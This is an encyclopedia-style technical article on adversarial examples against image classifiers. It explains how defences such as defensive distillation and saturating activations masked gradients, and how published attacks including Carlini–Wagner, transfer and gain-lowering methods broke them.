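# Defences against adversarial examples that transform the input or modify the network, and the attacks that broke them

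## What adversarial examples are and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Most studies use a neural network that classifies pictures, and the change is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could make an adversarial example from every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and a good share of these also fooled networks that had not been used to make them.

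Some of the defences proposed since then transform the input before the classifier receives it, for instance by compressing the picture, resizing it at random or redrawing it with a generative model. Others modify the network itself, or the rule that turns its output into a label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concluded that later work had quickly refuted most published defences because the original tests were wrong or incomplete. Much of the subject is therefore about how to test a defence.

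### Pictures, norms and budgets

Most early experiments used one of two sets of small images. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton assembled, has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. ImageNet has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and is harder to classify and to defend. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

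Write x for the original picture, a list of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and y for its correct label. Let C(x) be the label that the classifier gives. A changed picture x′ is an adversarial example if

C(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The budget stands in for the requirement that the picture still shows what it showed before. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

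In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three distances in common use and acknowledge that none matches human perception perfectly. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ between x and x′. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 (also written as 0.031 or 8) in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This shift is barely visible, but the attacker can apply it to all 3,072 values at once (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each), for a total L2 length of up to 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Turning one pixel of a grey-scale picture from black to white is a change of exactly 1 in all three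 norms, which is less than 1.74 in L2 but about 32 times the L-infinity budget. A budget therefore makes sense only with its norm. On MNIST the usual L-infinity budget is much larger, 0.3, because the pixels are nearly all black or white and people can often still read the digit.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly with no attack.

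### How attackers use the gradient

The last layers of a classifier compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network has done. It is usually −log of the probability for the correct class, which is near zero when that probability is near 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. Backpropagation, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, can also compute it with respect to each pixel value. The pixel derivatives make up the input gradient, ∇ₓL. Where an entry is positive, making that pixel slightly brighter slightly raises the loss.

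Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this one step caused a network with ordinary training to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

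Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum of the n pixel values. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255, m = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the shift is about 9.6, which is very large for a logit. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by less than 0.2 if every weight had size 0.1. Real networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the same argument to apply. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared chosen and random changes on MNIST. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network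 still classified about half of them correctly.

The one-step method trusts the gradient at x to hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip pulls any value more than ε from the original back to that limit and keeps it within the valid range from 0 to 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For training on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale). Four steps can move a value from its original level to the limit, which leaves three to correct course. They also started from a random point within the budget. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several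 pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, the networks in that experiment had informative gradients, which many defences remove.

Defences are usually compared with adversarial training, which computes adversarial examples against the network's current weights throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against twenty steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. The method has since improved. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust model at that budget reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set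 of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker has to work with. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, sort attackers by their access to the weights, to the model's answers and to its training data. With the grey-box case added, the main kinds are these:

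| Attacker | What the attacker has | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and the full defence, but not the random numbers it draws at test time | Follow the gradient of the defended model |
| Grey-box | The classifier, but no knowledge of the defence around it | Follow the gradient of the bare classifier |
| Black-box, score queries | The model's probabilities for any input the attacker submits | Estimate the gradient from small differences between answers |
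| Black-box, label-only queries | Only the model's top label for each input | Search for the boundary where the label changes |
| Black-box, transfer | Training data, query access or both | Train a substitute model, attack that, and submit the results |

Query attacks are slow; Carlini and colleagues say that needing more than 100,000 queries is not unusual. Transfer attacks need few queries or none, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one small digit-recognition network on another with half as many units per layer. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, while larger random noise caused it no errors.

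Carlini and colleagues insist that a serious test assume an attacker who knows how the defence works. They borrow the rule from cryptography, where designers assume that the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A defence may also keep a secret, such as random numbers it draws afresh for each input, as long as its owner can replace the secret easily and nobody can extract it by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues regard the grey-box test as a bare minimum that gives no evidence of how the defence will fare against later attacks. They ask instead for an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested.

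In principle, a defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands all other attackers, since they know less. Mahmood and colleagues warn against drawing that inference from experiments, where a white-box attack can fail simply because the gradient was not useful.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, named this problem gradient masking, in which the model's gradient is not useful to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, explains that the gradient may be too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest of ten levels. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded picture the same,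 so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. But somewhat larger changes still push pixels across the rounding boundaries, and some combination of them may well change the label.

An attack may fail because it is weak, not because the model is robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack could lower. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato and colleagues, 2018) describes how a practitioner can see gradient attacks fail and wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture and has no gradient. Attackers can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

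Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way someone built the defence. The cause may be an operation without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference depended on it. Their remedies include running the defence as it is but computing gradients through a smooth stand-in (BPDA, for Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), and averaging the gradient over many random draws (EOT, for Expectation over Transformation). They also list five warning signs that a test has run into masking:

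1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack has the same information and more chances to use it, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so extra knowledge should never hurt. Papernot and colleagues saw this in a network that they had trained on one-step adversarial examples of size 0.15. One-step attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time when they used the network's own gradient, and 38.54% of the time when they came from a substitute model.
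3. An attack with no limit on the change falls short of 100% success. Such an attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else. Even an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can beat guessing.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes mostly cancel out, which makes blind search very inefficient. If 100,000 random tries within the budget turn up something that the gradient attack missed, the gradient was leading nowhere.
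5. A larger budget brings no more success. It includes every change that the smaller budget allows, so success can only rise, and a much larger budget should raise it a lot.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had the pattern of results expected of a sound defence. Its accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, from 56.1% against one step to 50.0% against seven and 45.8% against twenty. It was 64.2% against seven-step examples from an independently trained copy of the network, a weaker black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues also attacked this defence and could not refute its claims.

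Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, and Carlini and colleagues expect that some worthless defences would pass every check even on their much longer list. Gradient-free attacks tend to perform poorly against randomised defences, so a black-box attack can do worse than a white-box one, as it should in a sound evaluation, even though both are failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

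## Defensive distillation: training a network on another network's probabilities

Defensive distillation changes only how a network is trained, not its input or architecture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted it from a compression technique in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). In ordinary distillation, a large network labels the training pictures with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels with little loss of accuracy. Papernot and colleagues made the two networks the same size because they wanted robustness, not compression. The defence appeared to stop a strong attack almost completely, but in July 2016 other researchers found that a small change to the attack made it effective again.

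### The procedure and the reasons for it

The method relies on a temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An ordinary network has T = 1. Raising T to 10 flattens the probabilities for logits of 2, 1 and 0 from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Training has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
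2. Run the teacher on every training picture at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might receive 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". These soft labels replace the original ones.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help, though they admitted that they had not proved it. An ordinary label pushes the network towards total confidence in one class, even when the picture has features of another. Soft labels show which classes resemble each other, which should keep the network from fitting the training pictures too tightly. In theory, however, the best possible second network reproduces the teacher, so any benefit has to come from training that falls short of the optimum.

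The other reason concerns the gradient. The derivative of a probability with respect to pixel k is

∂pᵢ/∂xₖ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σⱼ pⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂xₖ − ∂zⱼ/∂xₖ)

For fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks all of these derivatives. The output then changes more slowly around each picture, so an attacker should need a larger perturbation. Step 4 removes the factor 1/T, but Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to retain the low sensitivity learned in training. They added that "further formal analysis is needed".

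### The saliency-map attack and the first results

They tested the defence with the saliency-map attack, which much the same team had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still counts it among the best-known attacks. It changes a few pixels by a lot, so its budget is in the L0 norm. For a chosen wrong class t, the attacker computes two numbers for each pixel:

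αₖ = ∂Fₜ/∂xₖ and βₖ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xₖ

Here Fⱼ is the network's output for class j, α is the rate at which the target class's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and β is the same rate for all the other classes combined. A pixel scores α · |β| if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise. The attack turns the best-scoring pair of pixels fully on, recomputes the scores and repeats until the label becomes t or the budget runs out.

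Papernot and colleagues trained nine-layer networks that reached 99.51% clean accuracy on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10. They took 100 test pictures from each set and tried to turn each one into all nine other classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed more than 112 changed values, which is one seventh of an MNIST picture. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

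| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. It also made the gradients much smaller. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the number with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 without distillation to 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues reported that gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and took this as evidence of a smoother model.

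They measured robustness by the average share of input values that the attack had to change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20. That is close to the 14.3% limit at which the attack stopped, so the figure may mostly reflect failed attempts. They also argued that the defence would not start an "arms race", because existing attacks were close to optimal against any model and it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing about the distillation.

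### Why the attack failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the change of temperature in step 4. Training pushes the network's probabilities to match the labels. Because the softmax divides the logits by T, the network compensates by learning logits about T times larger. These logits also change about T times as fast when a pixel's value changes, which cancels the 1/T in the derivative above. Once the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down the enlarged logits. In Carlini and Wagner's replication on MNIST, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a network distilled at T = 100.

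Suppose an ordinary network's logit for the correct class exceeds the logit for a single rival by 5. The rival's probability p is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. The derivative of p with respect to the rival's logit is p(1 − p), about 0.0066, which is small but usable. After distillation at T = 100, the gap between the logits is 500, and p is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p as exactly zero, and the derivative is zero too. A gap of about 104 is enough to cause this. An attacker who divides the logits by 100 before applying the softmax restores the gap of 5 and the derivative of 0.0066.

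Papernot and colleagues ran their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰. Their confidence figures also fit this explanation. At T = 20, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 81.06%, counting wrong answers as zero. Its accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence in correct answers averaged more than 99%.

Resetting the temperature cannot remove any adversarial examples. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the distilled network gives every picture the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues themselves noted that the reset does not change the order of the classes. Its only effect is to deprive attackers of a gradient if they work from the softmax outputs.

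The saliency-map attack has two versions, one using softmax outputs and the other using logits, and accounts differ on which one Papernot's team ran in the original experiment. Carlini and Wagner took the published attack to use logits, then learned from its designers that the attack on distilled networks had used softmax outputs. Their longer paper, which followed a month later, analysed the two versions separately. The softmax version fails against distilled networks because its gradients round to zero.

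The logit version of the attack involves no softmax and no rounding to zero, but it fails too. Carlini and Wagner say this is because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. For example, brightening a pixel might raise the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack would skip this pixel because the other classes' logits rise overall, even if the least likely class only moves from −100 to −85 and still has no chance of being predicted. They argue that distillation magnifies the problem by making all logits larger. This seems incomplete, because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the pixels. The distilled network's logits must also differ in their proportions.

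### The first break

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T and taking the gradient of the resulting softmax. At each step they changed the pixel with the largest α − β. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so β = −α, and this pixel is the one that raises the target's probability fastest. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, just under 5% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures they tried between 1 and 100.

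As a control, Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on an ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They said the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. It is therefore weak evidence that distillation makes a network easier to attack, but it is inconsistent with the 200-fold drop in attack success found in the first experiments.

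Within days, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, distillation at T = 100 cut that attack's success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%. The paper did not address the new break, and a gradient that rounds to zero would be enough to stop a one-step attack. However, Carlini and Wagner observed in their longer paper that the fast gradient sign method still fails after the attacker divides the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

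### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The longer paper also introduced new attacks for all three norms. The L2 version looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by solving

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 length of the change, which keeps x′ close to the original picture. The attacker adjusts w, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of x′ stays between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels to that range instead can leave the search stuck, because a value pushed far past the limit no longer has a gradient to bring it back.

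The function f measures how far the network is from predicting the target class. Z(x′)ₜ is the target's logit, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 3 and the largest of the others is 8, f is 5, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. κ (kappa) is the confidence parameter. With κ = 0 the attack can't reduce f any further once the two logits are equal, while with κ = 20 it can keep reducing f until the target's logit is 20 higher.

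The constant c balances keeping the change small against changing the label. If c is too small, the picture barely changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, the label changes but the picture is altered more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used twenty rounds of binary search to find a suitable c for each picture, with 10,000 optimisation steps per round. They then rounded the pixels to whole brightness levels so that the result was a valid image file.

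They had compared seven candidates for f. The best needed about a third as much distortion as the worst, the cross-entropy loss preferred in earlier work. The gradient of that loss, which depends on the softmax, averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and about ½ at the adversarial example, so no single c worked for the whole search. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the two.

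Using logits also leaves the attack nearly unaffected by distillation, since there is no exponential to round to zero. If all logits are a hundred times larger, f (with κ = 0) is a hundred times larger, and dividing c by a hundred gives exactly the same problem as before. The attacker can find that value of c with the binary search, without knowing the temperature.

For the L0 norm, the attacker runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until no smaller set of pixels works. For L-infinity, the attacker penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. Carlini and Wagner tested all three on networks distilled at T = 100, and all three succeeded on 100% of pictures. The average changes they needed, with a random target class, were these:

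| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80% in both L2 and L-infinity distance. They were still tiny, with an L-infinity change of 0.023, which is less than 6 of the 255 brightness levels and well inside the usual budget of 8.

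They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. As Papernot and colleagues had found, the weaker saliency-map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose. The L2 attack had to change the images by about the same amount at every temperature; the correlation between temperature and the size of the change was −0.05.

### Attacks that never touch the distilled network's gradient

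Several of the defence's designers had shown in 2016 that an attacker could fool a distilled network without using its gradients. For *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, they distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each with the fast gradient sign method. The attack failed when they applied it directly, but succeeded at every temperature when they generated the adversarial examples on an undistilled substitute model and transferred them to the distilled networks. This pattern is a warning sign of gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer can defeat any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

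Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples transfer more reliably by raising their confidence parameter, κ, so that the first network misclassified the examples by a wider margin. An example that only just crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. They first tested two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing whether high-confidence examples transfer to any new defence, including those that block gradients completely.

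Two further attacks appeared in late 2017. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who sees only the output probabilities. For any two classes,

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

so the attacker can compute the Carlini and Wagner margin without access to the logits. The difficulty is that a distilled network returns many probabilities as exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Liu and colleagues added a small constant to each probability and random noise to the picture at every step. On a network distilled at T = 5, the noise raised targeted success from about 20% to over 85%. At T = 100, direct attacks succeeded only about a third of the time at best.

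Liu and colleagues did much better by making the examples on the T = 5 network and then using them against the T = 100 network, where about 79% worked. They acknowledged that this is not strictly a black-box attack, because it requires a second network with a low temperature, but suggested that an attacker might find one where a company sells several versions of a model or has upgraded an older version. They described their attack as the first black-box attack on distilled networks, but the substitute attack of 2016 came earlier and needed only labels.

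Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also used only the label. Their Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it gradually towards the original. At each step it tries a small random move sideways and then a small move closer, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The picture moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels until it can get no closer to the original. In a test on a large ImageNet network, the attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture.

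The attack uses no gradient, so masking the gradient does not hinder it. For the median image, distillation increased the squared L2 distance per pixel value from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. The L2 distance itself grew by about 8% and 52%. The fast gradient sign method failed on the same distilled networks. These results agree with the white-box ones. Distillation has little effect on MNIST and a modest effect on CIFAR-10, where the necessary changes were tiny even before distillation. Brendel and colleagues group the defence with networks whose saturating activations make the gradient vanish.

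### The designers' reply

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted both criticisms, that attackers could transfer examples from an undefended model and that the original method destroyed gradients without reducing the model's errors. Their new version keeps T = 1 throughout and passes on a different kind of information, the first network's uncertainty about each training picture.

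To measure this, they run the first network on each picture 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units on every run. The more the logits vary between runs, the more uncertain the network is. The second network has an additional outlier class for suspicious inputs, and its training labels divide the probability between that class and the correct one:

outlier class: α · σ(x)/σ_max, correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max

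Here σ(x) is the variation for picture x, σ_max is the largest variation in the training set, and α is now a weight, set to 0.9. A picture with half the maximum variation gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its true class. An extra term in the training loss, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the strongest wrong one, is meant to deal with very small perturbations. At test time, the defence succeeds if the network either gives an adversarial example its original label or classifies it as an outlier.

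On MNIST the new network had 97.28% clean accuracy, against 98.41% for an ordinary one, and labelled fewer than 1% of normal images as outliers. The ordinary network misclassified 90.8% of examples from a fast gradient attack, 92.2% from the saliency-map attack and 96.0% from a Carlini and Wagner-style optimisation attack. The new network correctly handled a large share of examples from the first two attacks when the L2 change was below 4. Above about 5, the perturbation began to alter the digit itself. The optimisation attack still succeeded when its confidence parameter was between 2 and 2.5.

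Papernot and McDaniel then transferred examples from other networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. These succeeded only about as often as the white-box attacks, which is evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is better than any for the original method, but it comes from one easy dataset and three existing attacks, none of which was an adaptive attack built around the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

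The extension drew less scrutiny than the original. Liu and colleagues and Brendel and colleagues, who published their attacks later in 2017, both tested the 2015 procedure. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions the extension in one sentence, as a fix for numerical instabilities. It treats the original as a case of gradient masking and gives it a separate entry only because of its popularity. Experiments on region-based classification later used distilled networks as a baseline.

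## Saturating and winner-take-all activations

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through an activation function. Two common ones are the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. Defensive distillation masked the gradient at the softmax without changing these functions. Two later defences targeted the activations, one by keeping units where the function is flat and the other by replacing the function with a discontinuous one.

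### Training units to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which a unit that adds up thousands of inputs also adds up thousands of tiny changes. They argued that neurons in the brain mostly cannot do this. Neurons receive signals through branching fibres called dendrites, whose ion channels limit linear summation to about 10 to 100 inputs. Many parts of a dendrite also behave like switches. Their voltage is either far below or far above the threshold, so a small disturbance rarely flips them.

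Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They trained ordinary networks so that most units were saturated, meaning that their totals lay where the activation function is flat and a small change in the total barely alters the output. The most direct way to make a network insensitive would be to penalise the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel, but this is expensive in a large network. They used a cheaper penalty, which Goroshin and LeCun had designed in 2013 for networks that reconstruct their own input:

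penalty = λ · Σₗ Σᵢ φ(hₗᵢ)

Here hₗᵢ is the total input to unit i in layer l, and φ measures how far that input is from the nearest flat region of the activation function. A ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so φ(z) = max(0, z). A sigmoid is never perfectly flat, so Nayebi and Ganguli used its slope, φ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.000045 at z = 10. They applied the penalty to every layer, including the logits.

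The weight λ had to rise gradually during training. For the sigmoid network it went from 0 to 1.74 in steps of 0.001, and for the ReLU network from 0 to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. This is probably because training relies on the same slopes as an attack, so a unit that saturates too early stops learning.

They tested the networks on MNIST against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25. Each cell below gives the clean accuracy, then the accuracy under attack. The adversarial training in the middle column used the same one-step attack.

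| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6%, 0% | 92.27%, 81.71% | 97.01%, 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1%, 0.41% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 95.24%, 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35%, 5.62% | 99.32%, 83.83% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks did better under attack than networks trained on adversarial examples, although they had never seen one.

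### The geometric explanation and the iterative attacks

To explain this, Nayebi and Ganguli measured how quickly the output probabilities changed along a straight line from a picture of one digit to a picture of another. The rate of change varied smoothly in an ordinary network, but in a saturated network it stayed close to zero for long stretches and peaked sharply where the label switched. At the switch, the saturated network was sensitive to one direction in the space of pictures, while the ordinary network was sensitive to several. They expected an attacker who follows gradients to have trouble crossing these flat stretches.

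A label can be easy to change even where the network's output probabilities barely change with the input. Large logits alone, as in a distilled network, can flatten the probabilities almost everywhere and sharpen the transitions between labels without moving any decision boundary.

Their second explanation concerned the weights. Saturated networks had heavy-tailed weights, with most values near zero and a few very large ones, as the connections between neurons in the brain do. Consider a linear classifier with one weight vector per class, w₁ and w₂, at right angles to each other, and a picture identical to w₁. The smallest L-infinity change that makes the classifier choose the second class is

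ε_min = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

The numerator is a squared length, and the denominator is the sum of the entries' absolute values. A vector of length 1 made of 10,000 equal entries of 0.01 has an absolute sum of 100, while one with a single entry of 1 has an absolute sum of 1. Evenly spread weights therefore let an attacker succeed with a much smaller change to each pixel. In simulations, heavy-tailed weights raised the threshold, measured relative to the average pixel value, by almost 40% over normally distributed weights. Weights drawn from a layer of a saturated network raised it by as much as 300% over weights from the same layer of an ordinary network.

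Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger, targeted attacks on the saturated sigmoid network. One used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step size as it runs. It usually fooled the ordinary network in fewer than 10 iterations, but in some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, it failed to fool the saturated network even after 30 million iterations. The other attack used L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. It usually fooled the ordinary network in one or two iterations but failed in most cases against the saturated one, even after 1,000 iterations and starting from the images that the network classified with the least confidence.

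Neither attack had a limit on how much it could change the image, so 30 million failed iterations suggest that the search was broken. The following year, Athalye and colleagues listed this kind of failure among the warning signs of gradient masking.

### A gradient too small to compute

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (April 2017), Brendel and Bethge trained their own three-layer sigmoid and ReLU networks on MNIST with the saturation penalty and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal and may have been little more than rounding errors.

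For 97.9% of the pictures, every entry of the gradient was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method left these pictures unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining pictures.

The zero gradients come from rounding. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each unit's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). When z is 20, the output is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero.

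Brendel and Bethge avoided zero gradients by lowering the gain, a factor g that multiplies the total inside the sigmoid, σ(g·z), and normally equals 1. If a unit's total is 5,000, then at a gain of 1 its output is 1 and its computed slope is zero. At a gain of 0.001 its output is σ(5), or 0.993, which is nearly the same, but the factor σ(1 − σ) in its slope is now 0.0066. The lower gain also shrinks the whole gradient, but this does not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs.

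They lowered the gain only while computing the gradient, then gave the resulting adversarial examples to the original network at full gain. The network's accuracy was 96.6% under the plain attack and 1.7% under the modified one. When they varied the gain, the attack worked very well at gains below 0.001. Above that, zeros began to appear in the gradient and the success rate fell accordingly.

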